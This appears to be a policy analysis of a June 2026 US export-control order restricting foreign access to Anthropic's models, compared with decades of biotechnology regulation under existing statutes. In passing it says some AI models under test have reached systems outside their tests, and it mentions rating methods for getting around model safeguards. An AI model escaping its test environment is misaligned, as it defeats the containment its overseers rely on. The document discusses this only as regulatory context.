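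A release happens when someone inspects an item in a way that reveals its technology or source code, or when people exchange that information in speech or writing. If an engineer in Texas shows a Brazilian colleague the confidential design of a controlled chip, that is an export to Brazil, although nothing has left Texas. If the colleague only uses a computer that contains the chip, the engineer has not released the design.

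Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private licence requirement that takes effect immediately, like the one Nvidia received in 2022. It was the first such letter to cover every foreign national in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

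### The two provisions that Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied first on section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will support military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A model that finds software flaws could plausibly help a foreign military gather intelligence, so the concern was reasonable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the concern had a factual basis in the public record.

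But the letter also covered Canadians, Germans and Japanese. Commerce could answer that the section mentions "diversion", and that a Chinese agency could easily use a customer in a friendly country as cover. That would justify some controls outside the named countries, but it is a much weaker reason for restricting every foreigner, including those who work as engineers at Anthropic.

Anthropic was also unlikely to get a licence under the section, because officials review applications with a presumption of denial, according to the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Anthropic's realistic option was to negotiate until Lutnick changed or withdrew the letter.

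The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, comes from the 2018 Act itself. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The text reproduced by LegalFix gives "informing a person that a license is required" as an example of such a control, so Congress approved of this kind of letter.

The power applies only to technologies that officials have identified under an earlier part of the section. The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* requires the identification process to involve several agencies and a period for public comment. Commerce would have to show that frontier models had been through this process, or persuade a judge that an interim control could come before it.

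Even if Commerce won both arguments, it would still have to identify an export, and the regulations did not clearly treat using a model over the internet as an export.

### Does using a model release its technology?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things that Commerce might regard as the export:

| Possible export | Fit with existing law | Whom a control would reach |
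|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Good, because they are the technology itself | Foreign employees who work with them directly; anyone abroad who receives a copy |
| Dangerous answers from the model | Arguable, if an answer contains controlled technical information | Foreign users who receive those answers |
| Any use of the model | Weakest, because the user receives no part of the model | Every foreign user |

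Lutnick's letter took the broadest approach. Fable 5's weights stay on servers Anthropic controls, and customers send it questions and receive answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology.

BIS had told companies much the same thing for years about cloud computing, in which customers use software or computing power on someone else's machines. In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) wrote that providing computing power is a service outside the regulations, because the provider doesn't send the user a controlled item, and that providers did not have to ask about customers' nationality. That advice may partly explain why Anthropic had no quick way to determine its customers' nationality in 2026.

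Under a 2011 opinion summarized by Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), cloud providers did not need deemed export licences for foreign staff who maintained their systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) then found that letting customers run a program online without downloading it was not an export of software.

BIS took a similar view of releases in a 2016 rule. It explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily release the item's technology, and that potential access to the technology is not a release.

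Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' access to restricted items over a network. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had this power. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it was still pending in the Senate when Lutnick sent his letter. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told the House that under existing law, "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items".

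The bill is good evidence of what legislators believed but weaker evidence of what the 2018 Act means, because Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), members talked mainly about Chinese companies renting advanced chips. Gabe Amo, a Democratic supporter, said only that current law did not "explicitly" cover remote access.

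### The case for Commerce's reading

Commerce can argue that the 2018 Act is broad and that the department's regulations may not use all the authority the Act grants. Under those regulations, advisory opinions also do not settle which items are subject to control. And Congress has appeared to accept BIS's power to define "export" broadly, since the deemed export rule treats revealing controlled technology to a Brazilian citizen in Texas as an export to Brazil. But these arguments support writing a new rule on remote access better than they support a letter that relied on the current definitions.

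The old opinions also concerned a rather different service. In 2009 BIS considered companies that rented out computers and could not see what their customers ran on them. Anthropic's own model does the work and returns instructions or code, so in that respect it is more like a consultant than a rented computer. BIS accepted in the 2009 opinion that providing technical instructions or consulting can be an export of technology. In the 2014 opinion it also warned that "there may be export of technology" even when no software leaves the country.

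Commerce could also point to distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train another model with some of the same abilities. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. If a rival can reproduce much of what makes a model valuable this way, letting it query the model starts to look like handing over the technology.

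Harvard Law Review replies with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. So making something possible to copy with a lot of effort does not normally count as releasing it. The comparison works less well for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can be an export, although Anthropic does not send its users the model in any form.

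Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better theory, based on the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use certain items, including software and equipment for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user the information needed to build such a tool, the answer might be controlled technology. Commerce would not have to argue that Anthropic had released the model, because Anthropic would plainly have released the answer.

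That theory could support a requirement to keep certain answers from foreigners, but it does not easily support a ban on using Fable 5 to translate a letter. Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that only a complete ban would work, which was the factual question in dispute. Lutnick's letter also named the models rather than any kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items the models might help someone build.

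Commerce's reading is therefore defensible for some dangerous answers, but it only weakly supports the order the department issued. EPA also stretched its mandate when it treated a living microbe as a "chemical substance", and no court has properly tested either reading.

### A lawsuit that ended too soon

A lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, nearly brought the question before a judge. The company had used Fable 5 to build and run its legal technology platform. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, asking the court to vacate the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction.

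Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also raised a sanctions-law rule protecting the free flow of "informational materials". A model's answers arguably qualify as such materials, but the rule is in a different statute from those Lutnick cited.

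The company dropped the case after access returned. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, its lawyer said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question remains unresolved, and may stay so if orders are short. A customer has little reason to keep suing once service returns, and a developer that needs officials' goodwill for its next release has good reason not to sue.

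### An order that worked as a warning

On June 26, the day some Mythos 5 access returned, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a process for later releases. Commerce did not need to send OpenAI a letter like the one it had sent Anthropic.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, linked export controls to the voluntary process in President Trump's June executive order. Under that process, developers could share models with the government up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how officials could get the next developer to take part, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

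That makes the programme less voluntary than FDA's food consultations. FDA can also act against a company that skips its review, but only on a legal ground described in the statute, such as a harmful food. AI developers have no comparable description of what would lead BIS to send a letter.

Kessler also told the committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review export licence applications, but do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. He said Commerce had based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that its AI testing centre handled such assessments. The senior Democrat on the committee, Gregory Meeks, objected that major policies increasingly came through private letters to individual companies.

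### Was it an emergency or a punishment?

The best defence of the order is that officials had to act before they could be certain. They had a report from a credible company that a widely available model could help attackers, and each day of delay gave more people a chance to use it. Existing law let officials act three days after release, when an ordinary rule would have taken months. This strongly supports the 1986 argument that agencies can use old statutes immediately.

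Urgency does not justify everything about the order. Officials could have acted on Friday and published their reasons the following week. They could also have told Anthropic what test its safeguards had to pass, or set an expiry date. Emergency orders under the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have expired automatically.

Critics suspected a political motive because the administration was already fighting Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as proof that the department had been right to expel the company. Officials reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

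A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A company's refusal to fix a weakness makes its product riskier, so the official's argument is partly about safety. But a company's attitude is not a ground for controls under either provision that Lutnick cited.

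The evidence is inconclusive. Amazon's finding was real, and the request to OpenAI suggests that officials had broader concerns about these models. But Anthropic got an order with criminal penalties, while OpenAI got only a request. Without a published standard, outsiders could not check whether the two companies' models presented different risks, so they had to judge the order largely by whether they trusted the officials who issued it.

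Anthropic itself had called for the government to have such a power. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that officials should be able to block a model that outside assessments found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. After the episode, the company began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards. Ratings would depend on how much new ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works for, and how easy it is to use and discover. The scale could fill part of the gap, but the companies being regulated would be writing it.

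### The wrong trigger for the danger

The order's main problem came from basing restrictions on nationality, and better procedure would not have solved it. An American criminal could have done as much harm with Fable 5's weakness as a foreign one, but export law gave Commerce no power to keep the model from Americans. The law did apply to Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

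The order protected against American attackers only by accident, because Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were American. If developers build nationality checks to prepare for the next order, they will be able to keep selling to Americans while a dangerous flaw remains.

Existing law would at least have let Commerce publish its standard. The regulations include a temporary category for technologies that officials have not yet classified permanently. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use it to publish which technical features of models concern the government, so that every developer would know which models need a licence. That would correct much of the secrecy and unequal treatment without waiting for Congress, but a licence would still depend on the user's nationality.

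## What the cases share and whether they carry over to frontier AI

How well the legal trigger for regulation matched the danger explains much of the difference between the American cases. In two of them, the trigger that officials took from an old statute was a poor match. One was a customer's nationality, which had little to do with how much damage Fable 5 could help that customer do. The other was a piece of plant virus DNA, which had little to do with whether a grass would clog an irrigation canal.

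### The American cases side by side

| Case | Reach | Powers | Courts | Adaptation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | All, without stretching the law | Approval before sale | Hook little disputed | Mostly through guidance | Long, expensive trials, as for any drug |
| Microbes used as pesticides | All, including small field tests | Permit before release | EPA's first permit upheld in 1986 | Interim policy ready in 1984 | Investors scared off by early disputes |
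| Other microbes | Mainly those with genes from another genus | Notice before production; a required finding since 2016 | Never directly tested | Eleven years to write the rule | Few products for outdoor use |
| Crops | Mainly those with plant pest DNA | Strong until deregulation, then none | 2020 rule cancelled in 2024 | Back to the rules of 1987 | About three years per petition in 2011 |
| Food from crops | Nearly all, by voluntary consultation | No approval for most foods | FDA won in 2000 | Mandatory notice proposed in 2001, never adopted | Cheap reviews, long fights over labels |
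| Animals and mosquitoes | Broad, with many exceptions at FDA's discretion | Approval before sale | FDA's authority upheld in 2019, its analysis faulted in 2020 | Risk categories in 2024 | Twenty years for a salmon; mosquito still unapproved |
| Private research and DNA sales | Mostly uncovered | Conditions on federal grants | Little tested | Stronger screening from 2026, for grantees | Careful suppliers undercut by careless ones |
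| June 2026 AI order | Foreign nationals only | Immediate licence requirement | Lawsuit dropped before a ruling | Issued in three days, withdrawn after eighteen | Both models shut off for everyone |

Existing laws worked best where developers had to prove safety before sale or release, and where the legal category was related to the danger. Drug law met both conditions. A drug is meant to change how the body works, which is also why it might hurt someone. Pesticide law came close, since a microbe that can displace a pest might displace other organisms too.

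The law failed or needed repair where the feature that triggered regulation was incidental to the risk. For example, companies could design crops to avoid the plant pest rule. Even when the law covered a product, the agency could be left judging the wrong harm. APHIS had no power to protect farmers from contaminated alfalfa, and FDA argued that it could not deny a salmon approval in order to protect wild fish. Nationality has similar weaknesses as a trigger for regulating AI.

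Engineered animals fit the pattern less well. FDA had strong powers over them, but those powers came from a drug law, which was an awkward fit. FDA's use of that law survived in court and kept engineered salmon out of ocean pens, but the awkward fit also caused problems. According to NSCEB staff, developers say that the United States is the only country that regulates animals under a drug law. Animals that qualify for FDA's lighter route must be shipped with a label saying that they contain an "unapproved drug", which puts off foreign buyers.

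Food is the reverse case, with a relevant hook and weak powers. It worked because nearly every developer took part anyway.

Eight cases are too few to separate the effect of legal powers from that of money and expertise. FDA had all three when it reviewed insulin, so the statute was only part of the reason the review succeeded.

### Three verdicts on the biotechnology record

In comments to USDA in January 2023, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours lighter regulation of biotechnology, argued that the main problem was that agencies had drifted from the framework's principles, rather than gaps in the law or confusion over jurisdiction (ITIF 2023). They had drifted especially from the principle that regulation should respond to an identified hazard, according to ITIF, which wrote that a gene's source does not show whether the resulting plant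 or animal is dangerous. It thought USDA had stayed closest to the principles and FDA's animal regulators had strayed farthest.

The history of crop regulation partly supports this. Congress gave USDA broader authority over weeds in 2000, but APHIS spent years deciding not to use it for engineered crops. That was the agency's choice, not a limit in the statute, although ITIF is unlikely to have wanted a broader review.

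ITIF is less convincing when it claims that the 1986 framework put the burden on agencies to identify a hazard rather than on innovators to prove safety. The framework stated that developers would demonstrate safety before commercialization. ITIF's reading better fits the 1992 guidance, which told agencies to intervene only where the safety benefit justified the cost. ITIF's comments also say little about private laboratories and DNA suppliers, where the gaps are real.

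NSCEB staff blame the delays on "laws that predate biotechnology", whose drafters did not expect the technology to change so quickly. Yet they also report that developers and others they consulted "overwhelmingly support" the Coordinated Framework and its focus on products. These findings are compatible because developers like the principle of regulating a product by its intended use, but complain that agencies often regulate it by how it was made.

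The staff's remedies are also more modest than their diagnosis suggests. They would mostly keep the old statutes, but they want Congress to create a coordinating office, require agencies to agree on which one leads each review, and exempt familiar products.

Jennifer Kuzma, a biotechnology policy scholar at North Carolina State University, is more concerned with who gets to challenge a decision. In *Governance of Gene-edited Plants*, Kuzma (2022) traces 45 years of crop regulation and finds that public disputes often forced agencies to improve their oversight. The lawsuit over ice-minus bacteria led to congressional hearings and helped bring about the framework. After activists found StarLink corn in taco shells, EPA stopped approving crops for animal feed alone.

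She also describes the case of ProdiGene, which had grown maize engineered to make pharmaceuticals. Stray plants came up the next season among soybeans intended for food. USDA fined the company $250,000, and it had to repay the government $3 million for destroying the soybeans. In 2003, USDA published stricter rules for growing such crops.

Public pressure did not always produce more oversight. After organic farmers won court rulings over engineered alfalfa, members of the House Agriculture Committee questioned in January 2011 whether USDA had any authority over engineered crops. A week later, USDA approved the alfalfa without restrictions. It then began to interpret its plant pest powers more narrowly, and by 2020 it had exempted more than a hundred plants. Kuzma notes that USDA put its exemption letters online only after lawyers and scientists requested them under the Freedom of Information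 Act.

Her main recommendation is a public register of gene-edited crops, including exempt ones. She was writing about the 2020 rule, which a court has since cancelled. The problem remains under the revived 1987 rules, because a developer who is sure that a plant contains no pest DNA does not have to consult APHIS.

Kuzma's point about legitimacy applies to the June AI order too, since Commerce published neither a standard nor its analysis.

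### Whether good outcomes are evidence of good law

Engineered food has a good safety record, but that may not be because of the law. If hardly any of the crops were dangerous to begin with, a weak system would have produced the same result.

Suppose there are 100 new products. A strong system stops nine in ten of the dangerous ones, a weak system stops one in ten, and every dangerous product that gets through causes visible harm.

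| Share of products that are dangerous | Chance of a clean record under the strong system | Chance of a clean record under the weak system |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| One in a thousand | 99% | 91% |

A clean safety record is excellent evidence of a strong regulatory system when danger is common, but almost no evidence when danger is rare. ITIF says that novel hazards from genetic engineering are "rare or absent". If that is right, the good record of engineered food supports lighter regulation of similar food, but it is very little evidence of how well the 1986 approach would cope with a more dangerous technology.

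Cases where controls failed help separate the explanations. StarLink reached grocery shelves, and unapproved rice spread through the country's supply. Both episodes were expensive, but neither led to a documented illness. This suggests that the health hazards of these crops, at least, were small.

Another way to test whether the reviews prevented harm is to follow the plants that skipped them. APHIS often exempted plants simply because they lacked plant pest DNA, which had little to do with risk, whereas regulators normally exempt the products they consider safest. The exempt and regulated plants may therefore have been similar enough to compare, although they differed in age and in the techniques used to make them. If the exempt plants caused no more trouble than the regulated ones over many years, that would be good evidence that the reviews had prevented little. Without a register, nobody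 can do this study properly.

Agencies could also publish what their reviews changed. A long list of products withdrawn or redesigned after an official spotted a problem would suggest that the reviews were useful. The known examples are mixed. EPA kept StarLink out of approved food uses, but the company itself found the allergen in the soybean it was developing with a Brazil nut gene.

Kuzma offers a third explanation, that outsiders kept a flawed system safe. She thinks it entirely possible that food allergies or harm to wildlife would have appeared without the public fights. But she does not identify a product that those fights stopped from hurting anyone, and she acknowledges that her historical method cannot settle the matter. Her evidence is stronger on why the rules changed than on how much harm the changes prevented.

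The record of medicines is more informative because some of the hazards were large. A gene therapy trial killed Jesse Gelsinger, and growth hormone from cadavers gave patients a fatal brain disease. A drug regulator's successes and failures in managing such dangers are some evidence of how well its powers work.

The best equivalent for AI would be for researchers to give evaluators a model with a hidden dangerous ability and see whether they find it, much as researchers tested DNA suppliers by placing suspicious orders. A clean record with past models would be weaker evidence, since a new model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked.

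### Whether AI divides into products with known uses

The 1986 framework sorted products by use. Officials can do the same with much of AI, such as software that reads mammograms or decides on loans.

Defenders of the precedent can add that gene splicing was also a general-purpose technique. Officials regulated the drugs and crops made with it rather than the technique itself. On this view, officials should treat a frontier model the same way and regulate what people build with it.

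Genetic engineering differs from frontier AI in how much work it takes to get from the technique to a use. A biologist needed years to turn gene splicing into a medicine or a mosquito, and agencies could review each new product. A person using a general AI model can switch from translating a letter to searching for software flaws by typing a different request. Many dangerous uses involve no second product that another agency could review, so someone has to examine the model itself.

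This premise therefore holds for specialized applications and mostly fails for the general model underneath them.

### Whether harm waits for a sale

The 1986 framework did not fully cover laboratory research, but this mattered less than fears in the 1970s had suggested, because the standard laboratory bacterium survived poorly outside the laboratory.

AI developers don't have an equally reassuring form of containment. They test models inside computer systems, which the models are good at operating, and some models have already reached systems outside their tests.

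The known damage from these incidents was small, which is a fair argument for waiting. Most recorded harm from AI still involves customers or the people they target, and existing law covers much of it. But the argument for waiting depends on the next incident also being small, and companies often use the least familiar models internally before any customer sees them.

### Whether an expert regulator already exists

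When FDA reviewed engineered insulin, it had both long experience and the authority to reject it. For AI, expertise and authority are in different offices of the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models but cannot keep them off the market. The Bureau of Industry and Security can require an export licence, but only for a transfer to a foreigner.

The two offices did work together in June, when the testing centre assessed Anthropic's new safeguards before BIS lifted its controls. Supporters of the existing-law approach could see this as the start of a capable regulator, built without waiting for Congress. Agencies have learned on the job before. NIH barely considered how ice-minus bacteria might spread, but within two years EPA had studied the question in detail.

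But EPA had a permit system to use once it understood the question. Even if the AI testing centre became equally expert, it could still have to rely on developers' cooperation or on a trade law designed for another purpose. Its budget also depends on Congress, which limits even this way of avoiding new legislation.

### Years for a crop, months for a model

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 in June. USDA said in 2011 that it took about three years on average to decide a crop petition. If new models kept arriving every two months, about eighteen would come out in that time.

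That comparison is a little unfair to the old agencies, which can move quickly when a product is familiar and the question is narrow. FDA approved engineered insulin in about five months. NSCEB staff calculate that three agencies reviewed the Rainbow papaya in two years, and certain crop reviews under the 2020 rule took 41 days on average. A 41-day review would fit between the two Mythos releases.

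NSCEB staff also propose ways to speed up reviews, such as reviewing a common base organism once and then looking only at what each developer has changed. An AI regulator could similarly review a company's security and testing methods once, then concentrate on each model's new abilities. This would be harder with AI because a new round of training can change a model in ways its developer discovers only by testing it, whereas a developer can usually list the genes it added to a well-known microbe.

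They also propose conditional approval, with limits on use and continued monitoring while developers collect more data. This suits AI quite well. Anthropic has already released Mythos 5 to a small group of partners, and a regulator could require that kind of staged release for the riskiest models. The staff also want agencies to use AI to sort applications by risk, which might help regulators work faster.

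Rulemaking is slow. EPA worked on its microbe rule for eleven years. Commerce acted much faster in June by using emergency powers, but those powers leave less time to gather evidence and explain decisions. Europe's long wait for new rules on edited plants shows that a dedicated statute does not automatically prevent delays. An AI law would need a quick way to update its technical details, as Australia does through its gene technology regulations.

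### Why stretching a statute is riskier now

When EPA decided that a microbe was a chemical substance, it did not have to persuade a judge that this was the best reading of the law, because judges still deferred to agencies under *Chevron*. The Supreme Court ended that deference in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains that judges must now use their own judgement on legal questions and may no longer presume that an unclear statute gives an agency the power to interpret it.

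A 2024 commentary in Fortune argued that the ruling had weakened agencies' ability to make rules for AI. The law firm McCarter & English thinks it changes little where Congress has clearly authorized an agency to act. They can both be right, because the effect depends on how clearly the statute grants authority. FDA's power over a drug made by bacteria is still secure because the statute plainly covers it. Readings like EPA's are at risk, and Congress has not given any agency clear authority over frontier models in general.

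The change can also help people who want more regulation, because an agency may lose in court if it reads its mandate too narrowly. ASAE's *For Associations, the New Era of Administrative Law Brings Opportunities and Risks* (2026) describes a Maryland case in which a federal court used *Loper Bright* against a Trump administration rule on health insurance markets, because the statute probably required more protection than the rule gave.

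The other obstacle is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they accept that a statute allows executive action of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court has not settled whether national security is exempt, though people often assume it is.

The leading recent case is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on February 20, 2026. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs under a 1977 law that lets presidents "regulate" imports. The government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The Court ruled 6–3 that the law did not authorize tariffs.

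The justices in the majority disagreed about why. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine. They said that it has no exception for emergency statutes and that it still applied even though tariffs involve foreign policy. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way and saw no need for the doctrine. Justice Kavanaugh, joined in dissent by Justices Thomas and Alito, argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs and national security.

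That leaves three justices on each side of the question and three who did not rely on the doctrine. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) advises litigants that urgency no longer excuses unclear authority, but notes that wartime might be different. The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". An administration therefore takes a real risk if it relies on a national security exception, as does a developer that counts on the doctrine to defeat an order.

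Three months before the Anthropic order, *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) considered what the Learning Resources ruling might mean for export controls on civilian technology. Del Terzo followed Gorsuch's approach of asking whether the president would have any constitutional power to act without the statute. For ordinary commercial technology the answer is probably no, since a president has no inherent power to stop a company from selling its products abroad. For military technology, the president's role as commander in chief might supply some authority. The 2018 export control law is also more specific than the law behind the tariffs.

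A model like Fable 5 falls between those categories because it can both look for weaknesses in a foreign network and help a shop write its advertisements. Commerce could also argue that switching off two products for eighteen days is too small to be a major question. That is plausible for the June order, but it would be much less plausible if Commerce used the same statute to build a permanent licensing system for every frontier model, which a full substitute for new legislation would require.

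The history of TikTok suggests that passing a dedicated law is safer than stretching an existing one. In his first term, President Trump tried to ban the app under the same 1977 emergency law, but courts blocked the ban because that law protects the exchange of informational materials. Years later, in 2024, Congress passed a statute aimed at apps controlled by foreign adversaries, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

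### How scholars assess historical analogies for AI

Researchers have looked for lessons for AI in many older technologies, especially nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. The review does not cover biotechnology, but it is useful here for its main finding that an analogy needs a close match only if someone wants to copy a policy. When the technologies are quite different, an analogy can still provide warnings, concepts and a wider range of options.

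Several of the differences that Hatz found between AI and nuclear technology also separate AI from genetic engineering. AI changes very quickly, and software is harder to monitor than physical material. But private companies led the commercial development of engineered drugs and crops, as they do with AI, so biotechnology is a closer match than nuclear technology in that respect. Hatz also relays a warning, which applies to any such comparison, that nobody can rerun history with a different policy. Nobody can know, for example, how biotechnology would have developed if Congress had passed the 1977 bills.

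In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer of RAND, a policy research organization, compares genetic engineering with nuclear technology, the internet and encryption. He suggests that a governance model like the one for genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible but could pose great risks. He thinks the nuclear model may fit better if dangerous AI takes enormous resources and depends on equipment that governments can monitor.

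By those criteria, frontier AI belongs in both groups at different times. Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialized chips, which governments can count. Once someone publishes the weights, many more people can use the model, and it becomes an accessible technology. Vermeer's suggestion also concerns how genetic engineering was governed in general, so it is not an endorsement of relying on old statutes.

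The choice of comparison can influence policy. According to the genome editing case study in Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, some people saw edited crops as a continuation of ordinary breeding, while others saw a new technology that raised new questions. Calling AI "just software" is a similar choice. The description is accurate, but it makes existing software law seem sufficient before anyone has checked what that law covers.

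*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, draws a different lesson from the early years of biotechnology in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the autumn of 1976, a citizens' board met there twice a week to decide how Harvard and MIT could do recombinant DNA research. The city passed its own ordinance in February 1977, requiring inspections that federal guidelines did not. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The ordinance clearly did not drive companies away, though the universities would probably have attracted them with or without it.

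The essay also discusses the polygraph, or lie detector, which was at first left to existing institutions. American courts were sceptical from the 1920s and largely kept its results out of trials, but judges had no power over its use elsewhere. Employers were free to use it, and by 1983 they were giving job applicants and workers more than a million tests a year. In 1988 Congress passed a law specifically to ban most polygraph testing by private employers.
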